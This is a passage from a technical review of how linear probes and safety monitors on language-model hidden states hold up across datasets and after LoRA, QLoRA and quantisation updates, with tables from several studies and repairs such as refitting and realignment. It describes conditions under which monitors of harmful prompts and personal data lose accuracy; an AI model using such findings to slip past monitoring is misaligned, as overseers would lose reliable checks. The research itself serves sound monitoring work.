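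How well a probe seems to transfer depends partly on the metric. In one test by Wang and colleagues, a probe on Llama-3.1-8B was 99.4% accurate on its own datasets but recognised only 7.5% of the malicious prompts in HarmBench, an unseen set. A shift in the scores could explain such a result even if the probe still ranks prompts fairly well. *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) describes earlier work that held out each dataset in turn and used AUC, which measures ranking. It found a gap of 8 to 16 points, which is serious but far from a total collapse.

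A probe that fails on a new dataset in the base model will probably fail on it in the adapted model too, and the adapter would not be the cause. The probe therefore needs to be tested on the same questions in both models.

### Changing only the adapter

The wording, chat template, token position and layer must also be identical in the two runs. Small changes to the prompt can affect the probe's results as much as an adapter does. When David and Fomin added an instruction to read the message carefully, and applied the probe at the end of that instruction, AUC on one dataset fell from 0.83 to 0.63.

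Yen found a less visible example in Mistral-7B-Instruct. The chat template inserted a beginning-of-sequence token, and the tokenizer then added a second one. With the duplicate token, the probe's AUC was 0.534. Removing the duplicate changed both the AUC and the layer the procedure selected.

Layer indexing errors can occur at the end of the network as well as at the start. In the version of the HuggingFace library that Yen used, the last entry in the list of hidden states comes after a final normalisation step. The average vector length fell from 393 to 273 between the last two entries, so an off-by-one error there means comparing vectors on different scales. Running an untrained adapter first, as in the previous section, should catch most of these problems.

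Duan's experiment is a useful template. It scores each frozen probe on the same held-out prompts before and after the update, and repeats this with five probes trained on different 85% samples of the training data. It includes only probes with a base AUC of at least 0.75, because a weak probe's AUC has little room to fall. The main outcome is the change in AUC. A fall of 0.05 or more counts as a big drop, and a final AUC below 0.70 counts as a failure.

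The probe should also keep its original threshold when it is applied to the adapter. Shire and Kim estimate the false alarm rate by randomly splitting their harmless prompts into one set for choosing the threshold and another for testing it. They repeat this 1,000 times so that the estimate doesn't depend on a single split.

### Old labels and new behaviour

In Duan's experiment, the labels describe the prompts, so they are the same for both models. Even the "refusal-compliance" probe separates unsafe prompts from safe ones that sound unsafe, without checking whether the model refuses.

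An adapter can change the correctness, known/unknown and refusal labels, because it can teach the model a fact, make it forget one or make it decline a question it used to answer. We then have two sets of labels, and need to test separately whether the old probe still predicts the old labels and whether it predicts the new behaviour.

Two sources of probes, two sets of hidden states and two sets of labels give eight possible tests. In the table, the base probe was always trained on the base model's labels, and each refit probe was trained on the labels named in its row.

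| Probe | Hidden states | Labels | What the AUC measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Base | Base | Whether the probe works at all |
| Base | Adapted | Base | Whether the old probe still reads the old label |
| Base | Adapted | Adapted | Whether the old probe predicts the new behaviour |
| Base | Base | Adapted | How well the old scores already predicted the new behaviour |
| Refit | Adapted | Base | Whether the old label is still linearly readable |
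| Refit | Adapted | Adapted | Whether the new behaviour is linearly readable |
| Refit | Base | Base | Whether the new probe also reads the old label in the base model |
| Refit | Base | Adapted | Whether the new probe can predict the new behaviour from the old hidden states |

An invented example shows how far the second and third rows can differ. Suppose the base model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly. After training with an adapter that makes it more cautious, it answers only 45 of those 60 correctly and declines or gets wrong the other 55 questions. In both models, an ideal probe gives the same high score to each of the original 60 questions and the same low score to each of the remaining 40. Its AUC for the old label is 1.

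For the new label, each of the 45 positives outranks 40 of the 55 negatives and ties with the other 15, so the AUC is (40 + 7.5)/55 = 0.86. The hidden states have not moved along the probe direction, but someone who measured only this second AUC might conclude that the adapter had damaged the probe.

### Transfer loss and recovery fraction

Once the label is fixed, three AUCs summarise most of what happened: the base probe on the base model, the frozen probe on the adapted model and a refit probe on the adapted model. From these we get

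transfer loss = base AUC − frozen AUC

recovery fraction = (refit AUC − frozen AUC) / (base AUC − frozen AUC)

Suppose a probe's AUC is 0.90 on the base model, 0.78 when applied unchanged to the adapted model, and 0.88 after refitting on the adapted model. The transfer loss is 0.12. Refitting recovers 0.10 of that, so the recovery fraction is 0.10/0.12 = 0.83. Most of the information is still linearly readable, but along a different direction from the one the frozen probe uses. The remaining 0.02 could be a real loss or noise.

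The refit probe needs the same number of training questions and the same split as the base probe, or the comparison will partly reflect the amount of data. The fraction becomes meaningless when the transfer loss is small. With AUCs of 0.90, 0.89 and 0.91, it is 2. It makes sense to report it only when the loss exceeds some minimum, such as Duan's 0.05, and to bootstrap all three AUCs on the same resampled questions.

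The formula can also use the AUC of any repaired probe in place of the refit AUC. According to Shire and Kim, Duan counts a repair as successful if it recovers at least half of the lost AUC or brings the AUC above 0.70. The second condition is lenient for a case like ours, where the frozen probe's AUC is already 0.78 before any repair.

### An adapter that refuses nearly everything

Suppose a model with an adapter declines 950 of 1,000 questions and answers 30 of the remaining 50 correctly. The majority baseline has an accuracy of 95% for refusal and, if refusals count as wrong answers, 97% for correctness. Its balanced accuracy is only 0.5 in both cases.

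A less obvious problem is that a high AUC for correctness would almost entirely reflect how well the probe predicts which questions the model will answer. This is because, of the 30 × 970 = 29,100 pairs of a right answer and a "wrong" one, 28,500 (98%) have a refusal as the "wrong" answer.

Leaving out the refusals fixes this, but only 30 right and 20 wrong answers remain. By a standard approximation, an AUC of 0.75 with so few answers would have a 95% interval from about 0.62 to 0.88. These 50 questions are also the only ones the adapted model answered, so they may be unusually easy. For such an adapter, every reported AUC should include the refusal rate, and the base model's old labels are often the only ones with enough examples in both classes.

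## What probes find within a single model

Most published studies train a probe on one model's hidden states and test it on the same model's answers to other questions. These studies show how well a probe can work on a model without an adapter, and which mistakes it still makes. Some of the reported success depends heavily on the baseline used for comparison, so the baselines need close attention too.

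### A correctness direction from trivia

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained their mean-difference probe on TriviaQA for six models from three families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They set aside 10,000 questions to choose the layer. AUC was low in the early layers and levelled off around the middle of the network. The best layer was 14 of 32 for Llama 3.1 8B, but 76 of 80 for Llama 3.3 70B.

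They then applied the probe, without retraining, to five other datasets. Three contain questions about single facts: which country a city is in, when a notable person was born, and which country won a given Olympic event. The other two contain simple arithmetic ("What is 5 plus 2?") and GSM8K's word problems. For comparison, they trained a text-only classifier on the same TriviaQA labels, using logistic regression on a 3,072-number embedding of each question from a separate OpenAI model. The table gives the range of AUCs over the six models.

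| Test questions | Probe | Text-only classifier |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (held out) | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 |
| Birth years | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 |
| Cities | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 |
| Olympic medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 |
| GSM8K | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 |

On trivia, the text-only classifier did better than the probe for five of the six models. A more flexible one, built from decision trees, did better than the probe for all six, with AUCs of 0.83 to 0.90. The text alone would therefore have been enough to predict errors on more trivia questions.

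The probe outperforms the text-only classifier on new datasets, by a large margin for cities and birth years. Its advantage is less clear for the Olympic questions, where the text-only classifier scored higher for Qwen 2.5 7B (0.622 against 0.586) and nearly matched the probe for Mistral 7B. Asking the model to state its confidence as a percentage usually worked less well than the probe. One exception was Llama 3.3 70B on simple arithmetic, where stated confidence had an AUC of 0.913 and the probe 0.835.

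The trivia probe did well on simple arithmetic but failed on GSM8K. Choosing the best layer for GSM8K raised its AUC there only to 0.55–0.68. A probe trained on GSM8K was 65% to 67% accurate, compared with about 50% for the trivia probe. (These seem to be balanced accuracies, because the trivia probe stays at 50% for every model even though the models' success rates differ widely.) The hidden states therefore contain some information about success on word problems, but most of it lies outside the direction the trivia probe uses.

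Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suggest that factual recall and reasoning rely on different internal mechanisms. It may also matter that a word problem takes several steps, most of which the model has probably not done by the last token of the question.

The threshold often failed to transfer even when the ranking did. For Ministral 8B on cities, the trivia probe had an AUC of 0.840, which would give an accuracy of about 76% at the best threshold if the scores were Gaussian with equal spreads. With the threshold from TriviaQA, its accuracy was 50.0%, while a probe trained on cities reached 77.4%. This looks like the shift that an adapter can cause, but here only the questions changed.

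Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues interpret the direction as a kind of confidence, partly because "I don't know" replies, which some models gave even though the prompt demanded an answer, score low on it. Their most extreme examples fit this interpretation. For Mistral 7B, the lowest-scoring failures on birth years include an "I don't know" about Victoria, a member of the German royal family, while the highest-scoring right answers are about Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein. But the more confident answers in these examples are also about more famous people, so a direction that tracked only how often a name appears in the training data might produce much the same order.

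### Separating ignorance from recency

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, a preprint by Vladimir Kazei, examines whether correctness probes detect anything beyond the question itself. Kazei designed its dataset, ConfabQA, to address two confounds, using 784 questions about science, history, culture and cinema.

The first concerns the training cutoff, the date when a model's training data ends. Many test sets mix easy questions about the past with questions about events after the cutoff. The model gets most of the easy questions right and most of the post-cutoff ones wrong, so a probe that detects recent events will look like a correctness probe. ConfabQA adds 153 obscure questions about events before the cutoff to 143 well-known ones and 488 post-cutoff ones. One obscure question is who won the Academy Award for Best Actor at the 1968 ceremony. The answer, Rod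 Steiger, was probably in the training data, but Qwen3-1.7B confidently names someone else. The model answers 62.2% of the well-known questions correctly, 33.3% of the obscure ones and 19.5% of the post-cutoff ones.

The second confound is the wording of the question. Nearly every post-cutoff question names a year, and some topics are harder than others. Kazei compares the probe with four baselines, all logistic regressions that never see the hidden state:

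- the words and word pairs in the question, weighted by rarity;
- eight simple measurements, such as the question's length, its year and the number of capitalised words;
- the same measurements plus the domain;
- all of these plus the category (well-known, obscure or post-cutoff), which is a human guess at the difficulty.

The margin is the probe's accuracy at its best layer minus the accuracy of the best baseline. For Qwen3-1.7B, the correctness probe has almost no margin.

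| Questions | Majority baseline | Best prompt baseline | Probe | Margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 784 | 70.0% | 80.0% | 82.4% | +2.4 |
| Before the cutoff (296) | 52.7% | 81.8% | 84.8% | +3.0 |
| Obscure only (153) | 66.7% | 83.0% | 80.5% | −2.5 |

If the majority baseline were the only comparison, the middle row would show a 32-point gain. The margins are no larger than the probe's variation between folds, which was three to six points. Choosing the best of 29 layers also raises the probe's score slightly. With shuffled labels, the margin still averaged +0.6 points, and Kazei advises against treating margins of about one point as evidence.

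The obscure category did not work as intended for Llama 3.2 3B, because the model answered about 115 of the 153 obscure questions correctly. It answered only one of the 488 post-cutoff questions correctly. A rule that predicts "right" for every question before the cutoff and "wrong" for all others would be 92.6% accurate. We can therefore learn very little about this model from the probe's 94.3% on ConfabQA.

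### Why the margin is larger for Llama

Kazei also ran the models on TriviaQA and on PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and works of varying popularity. For each model, Kazei averaged the margins over 30 random samples with equal numbers of right and wrong answers. Llama's margin was 24.9 points on PopQA and 21.3 on TriviaQA, while Qwen3-1.7B's margins were 4.4 and 9.6. Size doesn't seem to explain the difference, since the larger Qwen3-4B had a margin of only 5.8 on PopQA.

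Llama refuses 62.9% of the PopQA questions, and a refusal counts as a wrong answer, so its correctness probe might mostly detect refusals. To test this, Kazei removed the refusals and retrained the probes.

| Dataset | Model | Best prompt baseline | Probe | Margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | Qwen3-1.7B | 75.9% | 79.2% | +3.3 |
| PopQA | Llama 3.2 3B | 61.6% | 82.4% | +20.8 |
| TriviaQA | Qwen3-1.7B | 60.0% | 69.4% | +9.4 |
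| TriviaQA | Llama 3.2 3B | 56.5% | 74.2% | +17.7 |

About 83% of Llama's margin remains, so most of it comes from telling right answers from wrong ones. The paper concludes that Llama's hidden states contain much more information about correctness than Qwen's, and argues that the baselines do not explain the difference.

The PopQA results make this hard to accept. The two probes differ by only three points and the baselines by 14, so most of the difference in margin arises because the wording of a PopQA question predicts Qwen's errors well and Llama's badly. Sample size may contribute, since a classifier that counts words needs many examples and the Llama comparison had only 102 questions per class, against 355 for Qwen. But sample size can't explain all of the difference, because the Qwen3-4B comparison was also small and its margin stayed low. On TriviaQA, slightly more than half of the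 difference comes from the probes themselves.

The baselines were also fairly weak. Word counts can't separate famous names from obscure ones unless those names were in the training set, but an embedding from a large model probably can. This may be why the text-only classifier in *No Answer Needed* beat most probes on TriviaQA, while Kazei's baselines scored about 20 points below Llama's probe. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different Llama models and probes.

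Kazei attributes Llama's margin to its post-training. Meta trained Llama 3 to refuse questions that it would otherwise answer confidently and wrongly, and according to Kazei the reports on Qwen3 and Gemma describe nothing similar. However, *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) quotes a passage from the Gemma 2 report about training data meant to reduce hallucinations by encouraging refusals. Llama's procedure may still be more thorough, but the contrast is weaker than Kazei suggests.

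The models also differ in how well their probes transfer between datasets. Kazei trained a probe on each of the three datasets and tested it on the other two, with its scaling and threshold unchanged. Llama's probes beat the majority baseline by an average of 18.9 points within a dataset and 15.2 points on new datasets. The average margin fell from 13.1 points to −7.0 for Gemma 2 2B and from 8.7 to −1.2 for Qwen3-1.7B, so both models' probes were less accurate than the baseline on new datasets.

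Gemma's average is this low because of two tests on PopQA, where probes trained on ConfabQA and TriviaQA were only 38.3% and 46.8% accurate, compared with a majority baseline of 80.2%. These accuracies were measured at a fixed threshold, so a shift in the scores, as with Ministral on cities, might explain them. Gemma's low average is therefore weaker evidence against its correctness direction than it appears.

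### When the passage does not contain the answer

Studies of known/unknown status use several labels that sound alike. One group of studies labels questions by whether a given passage contains the answer. In *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability*, Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues (2023) tested three instruction-tuned models with 11 to 30 billion parameters. The models often answered questions when the passage gave them no basis for an answer. The researchers measured this with F1, which is high only if a model declines most unanswerable questions and rarely declines answerable ones. On three datasets, F1 was between 6 and 46 out of 100. When they added to the prompt that a question might be unanswerable, it rose to between 54 and 92.

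The models could evidently detect many of these questions but didn't act on this by default. To test whether answerability can be read from the hidden states without the hint, Slobodkin and colleagues trained a logistic regression on the last layer's hidden states at the first generated token, using 400 answerable and 400 unanswerable questions. They report that a linear classifier separates the two classes easily and also works on datasets it was not trained on. Their baseline used the embedding layer, where a token's vector does not yet depend on the passage or the question, so it can't show how much a classifier could learn from comparing the words of the passage with those of the question.

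Lavi, Milo and Geva (2026), in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, revisited unanswerability detection with instruction-tuned Llama-3-8B and Gemma-3-12B on four datasets. They computed a mean-difference direction at each layer for several token positions. They then added each direction to the hidden state and chose the one that most raised the probability of "un", the first token of "unanswerable".

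On the training dataset, logistic regression did somewhat better than the chosen direction. On other datasets, the share of unanswerable questions that it caught fell by 30.2 points on average, compared with 7.4 for the direction. Lavi and colleagues then adjusted the direction's threshold with labelled questions from each new dataset, which sometimes helped a lot. On Llama, a direction trained on MuSiQue, a set of multi-step questions, caught 18.5% of the unanswerable questions in SQuAD, a set based on Wikipedia, before the adjustment and 78.1% after it. Its F1, averaged over both classes, rose from 51.0 to 82.5, nearly matching the 82.7 of a direction trained on SQuAD itself, so the low score had come from the threshold.

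Lavi and colleagues did not readjust the logistic regression's threshold in the same way, so a poorly placed threshold may partly explain its poor transfer too. Wrong labels also limit the accuracy that any classifier could achieve. When they checked 100 of the direction's errors by hand, they judged 26 of the labels to be wrong.

*No Answer Needed* reports that a mean-difference probe on hidden states transferred better to new datasets than a logistic regression on text embeddings, and attributes this to the hidden states. But Lavi and colleagues found a similar gap between mean-difference probes and logistic regression when both used hidden states, so some of the advantage may come from the mean-difference method. Testing a mean-difference probe on the text embeddings would help separate the two explanations.

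### Features for known and unknown entities

Ferrando and colleagues asked whether a model recognises the person or thing that a question is about. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction has a feature that switches on when a weighted sum of the hidden state's entries, plus an offset, exceeds a threshold. A feature therefore has the same form as a linear probe, but the autoencoder learns the weights by reconstructing hidden states, without labels.

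They used the labels only to select features. They asked pretrained-only Gemma 2 models with two and nine billion parameters for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. They then looked for features that activated for a much larger share of one group than of the other, and ranked the features by how well each separated the two groups on its worst entity type.

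The best features were in the middle layers and worked for all four entity types. In Gemma 2 2B, for example, a known-entity feature responds to "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and an unknown-entity feature responds to "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". On 283 songs released after the models' training cutoff, the unknown-entity features were active more often and the known-entity features less often, as expected. The main findings also held in Llama 3.1 8B. However, the study excluded all entities between the known and unknown groups, which are the cases that would be hardest for a probe to classify.

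Ferrando and colleagues then tested the features in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. Adding the unknown-entity direction to its hidden states made it refuse almost every question, including questions about famous players. Adding the known-entity direction made refusals slightly less common. The chat model therefore still responds to directions found in the base model. But the added vectors were about twice as long as the hidden state, so the experiment doesn't measure how much the features contribute to an ordinary refusal.

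### Three labels that sound alike

Questions labelled "unanswerable from the passage", "fictional entity" or "fact not learned" can all lead to the reply "I don't know", but a question can have one of these labels without the others. The cases in the table are invented.

| Question | Unanswerable from the passage | Fictional entity | Fact not learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milne's birth year, with a passage about his plays, from a model that knows the year | yes | no | no |
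| Milne's birth year, with a passage that gives it, from a model that doesn't know it | no | no | yes |
| Milne's birth year, with no passage, from a model that doesn't know it | does not apply | no | yes |
| The birth year of a basketball player who never existed, with no passage | does not apply | yes | there is no fact to learn |

The first label depends only on the passage and the question, so it is the same for every model. A probe can predict it from whether the two match, which requires the model to read well but not to know anything about Milne. The second label depends on facts about the world. Models often fail to recognise invented names, but also many real ones, and a feature that detects unfamiliar names will respond to both in the same way.

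Only the third label describes what a particular model has learned, and it applies to single facts. A model may reliably identify Milne as the author of *Winnie-the-Pooh* and still be unable to produce his birth year. An entity feature could then indicate "known" just before the model confabulates the year.

A probe for one of these labels may therefore not work for another. Lavi and colleagues applied their passage-based directions to SelfAware, whose unanswerable questions include subjective and philosophical ones. F1 was between 71 and 79 after they adjusted the threshold, but only between 59 and 62 on CREPE, whose questions contain false assumptions. Neither dataset tests whether the directions detect facts that the model failed to learn. Kadavath and colleagues estimated known/unknown status from repeated answers to the same question. None of these other studies did, so they give only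 indirect evidence about that label.

### Refusal or confabulation

ConfabQA also allows a direct comparison between questions a model refuses and questions it answers wrongly. Kazei trained a probe to separate the two before the model generates anything.

| Model | Refusals among post-cutoff failures | Best prompt baseline | Probe | Margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 147 of 393 | 82.0% | 89.4% | +7.4 |
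| Gemma 2 2B | 245 of 444 | 67.6% | 83.9% | +16.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 475 of 487 | 93.6% | 95.8% | +2.2 |

Llama's small margin is within the variation between folds. The model refused so often that the comparison included only about 44 wrong answers, which left the probe little room to improve on the baseline. On PopQA and TriviaQA, where the classes are more balanced, a probe that separates Llama's refusals from all its other answers beat the best baseline by 18.4 and 25.4 points, respectively.

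A positive margin is less surprising for refusal than for correctness. The hidden states just before the model's first word are part of the computation that determines whether it refuses, so they must contain that information in some form. As Kazei points out, correctness depends on the outside world, and a model need not represent it at all.

All 147 of Qwen's refusals were on post-cutoff questions. On pre-cutoff questions, it gave 156 wrong answers and never refused. Qwen seems to refuse because a question sounds recent, and not knowing the answer is apparently not enough to make it refuse. The probe detects more than recent dates, because its margin is 9.6 points among post-cutoff questions alone. But we can't call it a probe for missing knowledge, because Qwen never refused an obscure pre-cutoff question that it couldn't answer.

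Qwen's probe may mostly detect the first word of the reply. It works best at the last layer, where a single matrix multiplication turns the hidden state into scores for the next token. When Kazei applied this multiplication to the probe's direction, the ten highest-scoring tokens were all forms of "as". Nearly all of Qwen's refusals begin with phrases such as "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023", and pushing the hidden state along the probe's direction mainly changes this opening.

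In the steering experiment's unmodified runs, all 30 of Qwen's refusals began with one of a few typical openers, but only three of the 30 wrong answers did. Checking the first word would therefore have a balanced accuracy of 95% on these questions, compared with the probe's 87% on the full set of refusals and wrong answers. The sample is small, and Kazei had chosen the openers with Qwen's refusals in mind. However, all four baselines in the paper use only the question, and the model's first token would have been much harder to beat. The same check would do badly for Gemma, where 53% of refusals and 13% of wrong answers began with such an opener. Gemma's probe also works best at layer 19, well before the output, so it is more convincing than Qwen's.

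The refusal labels are not entirely reliable either. Qwen3-1.7B graded its own answers and counted one as a refusal even though it falsely states that there is no US Treasury Secretary as of January 2025. A Gemini-based research tool regraded all 784 answers and classed 38 of the refusals as wrong answers. With its labels, the probe's margin over the word-count baseline fell from 7.7 to 3.9 points. Many ConfabQA questions also come from shared templates, and Kazei did not keep questions from the same template together when splitting the data. This may help the baselines as much as the probe.

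### Different models are not before-and-after comparisons

None of these studies compares a model with an adapted version of itself. The differences between Llama, Gemma and Qwen may well come from post-training, as Kazei believes, but the models also differ in their pretraining data and architecture. Comparing Qwen3-1.7B with Qwen3-4B helps rule out only model size as the cause. Isolating the effect of training requires testing the same probe on a single model before and after it is trained.

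Ferrando and colleagues come closest to testing whether features that separate known from unknown entities in a pretrained-only model work as well in its chat version. They used features from the pretrained model to change the chat model's hidden states, then measured how often the chat model refused. They did not test how well the features separated known from unknown entities in the chat model when its hidden states were unchanged.

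Good transfer between datasets doesn't guarantee good transfer to an adapter, because a new dataset changes the questions, while an adapter changes the model. Llama's correctness probe could do well on three datasets and still fail on an adapted model, while Gemma's, which did badly on new datasets, might still work on its original questions with an adapter.

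## Experiments that apply frozen probes to LoRA-adapted models

Duan measured how well frozen probes work after LoRA training on two instruction-tuned models, Google's Gemma-2-2B-it and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Each probe is a logistic regression that reads the last token of the prompt at one of six layers (4, 8, 12, 16, 20 or 24). Duan calls the probes monitors, because a developer would use them to flag prompts that need attention. There are four kinds:

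- harmfulness, which separates harmful prompts from harmless ones;
- personal data, which detects text containing personal information;
- high stakes, which separates synthetic prompts about serious situations from matching prompts about minor ones;
- "refusal-compliance", which separates the unsafe prompts in XSTest, a safety test set, from its safe prompts that merely sound unsafe.

Because its labels describe the prompts and not the model's refusals, "XSTest probe" is a more accurate name for the last kind.

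Duan applied 12 updates to the models. Five are forms of quantisation, which stores a model's numbers at lower precision to save memory. Three are rank-16 LoRA adapters, trained for general instruction following, for safety refusals and for rewriting text to remove personal information. Three more are the same adapters merged into the weights. The last is a QLoRA adapter, a LoRA adapter trained on top of a quantised model, in this case on safety data.

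Three of the quantised versions existed only for Qwen. With five probes per layer, this leaves 2,520 before-and-after tests. In the table, a big drop again means an AUC loss of at least 0.05, and a failure means a final AUC below 0.70.

| Update | Tests | Median change in AUC | Big drops | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation (INT8, NF4) | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Quantisation (GPTQ, AWQ) | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
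| Quantisation (W8A8) | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.75% |
| Merged LoRA | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.75% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.75% |

Quantisation hardly affected the probes, but about 45% of the tests with an adapter showed a big drop in probe performance. If the cut-off for a big drop is set anywhere between 0.03 and 0.07, the share of tests that show one stays below 7% for quantisation and above 35% for every kind of adapter.

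Merging made almost no difference, as expected. The median difference between paired tests is zero, and only three pairs show a big drop in one test but not the other. The merged row is therefore a useful numerical check, but it adds no independent evidence.

QLoRA has the worst results, and Duan describes it as especially damaging, but some of the extra damage may come from its training data. The QLoRA row covers only a safety adapter, while the LoRA row averages over three adapters trained on different data. Later in the study, harmfulness probes lost only 0.017 under the privacy adapter and degraded mainly under safety training.

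The evidence is also weaker than it looks, because all 1,680 tests with an adapter come from eight trained adapters, four per model. Duan's 95% interval for LoRA's share of big drops, 39.8% to 47.0%, is calculated as if every test were independent, so it's too narrow. When Duan trained the safety adapter with three different random seeds, the median change in AUC varied by up to 0.024, about two-thirds of the typical loss from LoRA. Someone who retrains an adapter on the same data should probably test the probe again.

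### Which probes lost the most

The share of big drops ranges from 57% for the personal data probes to 8% for the XSTest probes. These figures include the quantised models, which account for a third of each monitor's tests. We can mostly remove them from the figures, because the reported rates imply only 16 big drops and no failures across all the quantised models. The last two columns of the table show the result.

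| Monitor | Median base AUC | Median change in AUC | Big drops, all updates | Big drops, adapters only | Failures, adapters only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal data | 0.848 | −0.089 | 57% | 82–86% | 43% |
| Harmfulness | 0.946 | −0.024 | 36% | 50–54% | 6% |
| High stakes | 0.983 | −0.014 | 21% | 31% | 6% |
| XSTest | 0.993 | −0.005 | 8% | 8–12% | 0% |

A personal data probe therefore had a big drop in more than four out of five tests with an adapter. (The ranges are there because Duan doesn't report how the 16 big drops divide among the monitors, except that none was for high stakes.)

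The lower a monitor's base AUC, the more it lost. This is partly a property of the AUC scale. If scores are Gaussian with equal spreads, a probe with an AUC of 0.993 must lose 35% of its d′ (the distance between the class averages in units of their spread) for its AUC to fall by 0.05, while a probe that starts at 0.848 must lose only 19%. Converting the median changes to d′ gives losses of about 8% for XSTest, 12% for both harmfulness and high stakes, and 31% for personal data. The personal data probes seem unusually fragile, but the other three are closer together than their shares of big drops suggest.

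Duan offers two explanations for this fragility. One is that the probe detects small details of the text, which may lie along directions that fine-tuning easily shifts. The other is that one of the adapters directly retrains how the model handles personal information. The second can't be the main reason, because in Duan's repair experiment the personal data probes lost 0.13 to 0.15 under every update, including the safety updates.

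Duan concludes from the stability of the XSTest probes that retraining a behaviour need not damage the probe for it. The labels don't support this, because they mark whether a prompt is unsafe. Safety training changes which prompts the model refuses, not which prompts are unsafe.

Frozen probes may also lose more accuracy when they read a later position. Probes on the model's response lost 0.082 in AUC in a comparison of 12 tests, while probes on the prompt lost 0.030. The sample is small, but it suggests that the main results could understate the loss for anyone who monitors responses.

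Duan also tried to predict how much a probe's AUC would change before running the updated model, using only information such as the layer, the type of update, the base AUC and the spread of the base scores. For a type of update missing from the predictor's training data, the rank correlation between predicted and actual changes in AUC was 0.72, compared with 0.58 when the average loss from similar tests was used as the prediction. On an unseen model, the gain was much smaller (0.67 against 0.64). The predictor could help decide which probes to re-test first, but it can't replace re-testing because the data cover only two models.

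### Refitting and realignment

New probes trained on the updated models recovered almost all of the lost AUC, with a median recovery fraction of 0.981 over 42 tests.

Duan also tried a repair that, unlike refitting, needs no new labels. Duan ran unlabelled prompts through both models to collect pairs of hidden states, h from the base model and h′ from the adapted one, and then fitted a matrix A that maps each h′ as close as possible to its h. Duan doesn't name the fitting method, but a common choice is least squares, which minimises the sum of ‖Ah′ − h‖² over the prompts. The frozen probe then scores Ah′ instead of h′. Each combination of model, update and layer needs only one map, which every probe at that layer can use.

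The repaired score is

w·(Ah′) + b = (Aᵀw)·h′ + b

so realignment amounts to replacing the probe's weights w with Aᵀw. The result is still a linear probe on the adapted model's own hidden states. It can succeed only if those hidden states contain the information in linear form, which makes a successful repair good evidence of drift rather than loss.

Duan tested this in 216 cases. In 105 of them, the frozen probe had not lost enough performance to need repair. Realignment repaired all of the other 111, which were 51 cases for the personal data monitor, 27 for harmfulness, 24 for high stakes and nine for XSTest.

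A probe counts as "repaired" if its AUC ends above 0.70, which is a generous standard because most frozen probes never fell below that. The AUCs are more convincing evidence of recovery. The personal data probes returned to 0.853–0.861, compared with 0.855 on the base model, and the harmfulness probes to 0.954–0.958, compared with 0.951. These are the best label-free results for each monitor, so they may be slightly optimistic.

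As controls, Duan fitted the map after pairing each adapted hidden state with the base hidden state of a different prompt, and separately replaced the map with a random rotation. The probes performed much worse with either control than with no map, so the repair depends on matching the two models' hidden states for the same prompt.

Realignment is limited for labels that depend on the model's behaviour. A perfect map would give Ah′ = h, so the probe would produce its old score. This is ideal for detecting harmful prompts. But a correctness probe would still predict whether the *base* model answers correctly, even if the adapter has taught the model the answer or made it forget. Duan's repair therefore doesn't show that realignment would work for correctness on an adapted model.

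If the adapter is still separate from the weights, a developer can get the probe's original score without fitting anything by switching the adapter off and running the prompt through the base model, but this requires a second pass over the prompt. Realignment takes less compute to run and also works after the developer has merged the adapter and discarded the original weights, provided they fitted the map first.

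### A second test with refusal training

Bakker and Louizos (2026) reported a similar experiment on the XSTest task in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*. They tested Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using Duan's six layers and the same labels for safe and unsafe prompts. Their rank-16 LoRA and QLoRA adapters covered all the attention and feed-forward matrices. They trained the adapters on 256 or 512 examples from BeaverTails, another safety dataset. Half were safe requests with their original answers, and the other half were unsafe requests with a short refusal such as "I can't assist with harmful or illegal activity."

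At eight examples per update step, this is only 32 or 64 steps of training. It was still enough to damage the ordinary probes.

The table also has two columns for anchored probes, which don't read the hidden state directly. An anchored probe compares the hidden state h with those of a fixed set of example prompts, called anchors. For an anchor with hidden state a, the comparison is the angle

arccos( h·a / (‖h‖‖a‖) )

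With 315 anchors, each prompt becomes a list of 315 angles, which is the input to a logistic regression. A local anchored probe uses one layer, while a global one concatenates the hidden states from all six layers before computing the angles. The anchors' hidden states come from the original model, so the adapter changes only the prompt's hidden states. All figures are average changes in AUC, in points out of 100.

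| Model | Adapter | Examples | Ordinary probe | Global anchored | Local anchored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | QLoRA | 256 | −9.3 | −4.2 | −7.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | QLoRA | 512 | −9.8 | −3.3 | −7.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | LoRA | 256 | −9.7 | −3.3 | −6.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | LoRA | 512 | −8.0 | −3.6 | −4.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | QLoRA | 256 | −4.8 | −0.1 | −6.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | QLoRA | 512 | −5.8 | −1.2 | −7.5 |
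| Qwen2.5-7B | LoRA | 256 | −8.1 | −0.3 | −13.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | LoRA | 512 | −5.1 | −0.4 | −6.5 |

QLoRA is no worse than LoRA overall when both use the same data. This supports the suspicion that Duan's QLoRA result partly reflects the safety training. Doubling the data didn't consistently increase the damage.

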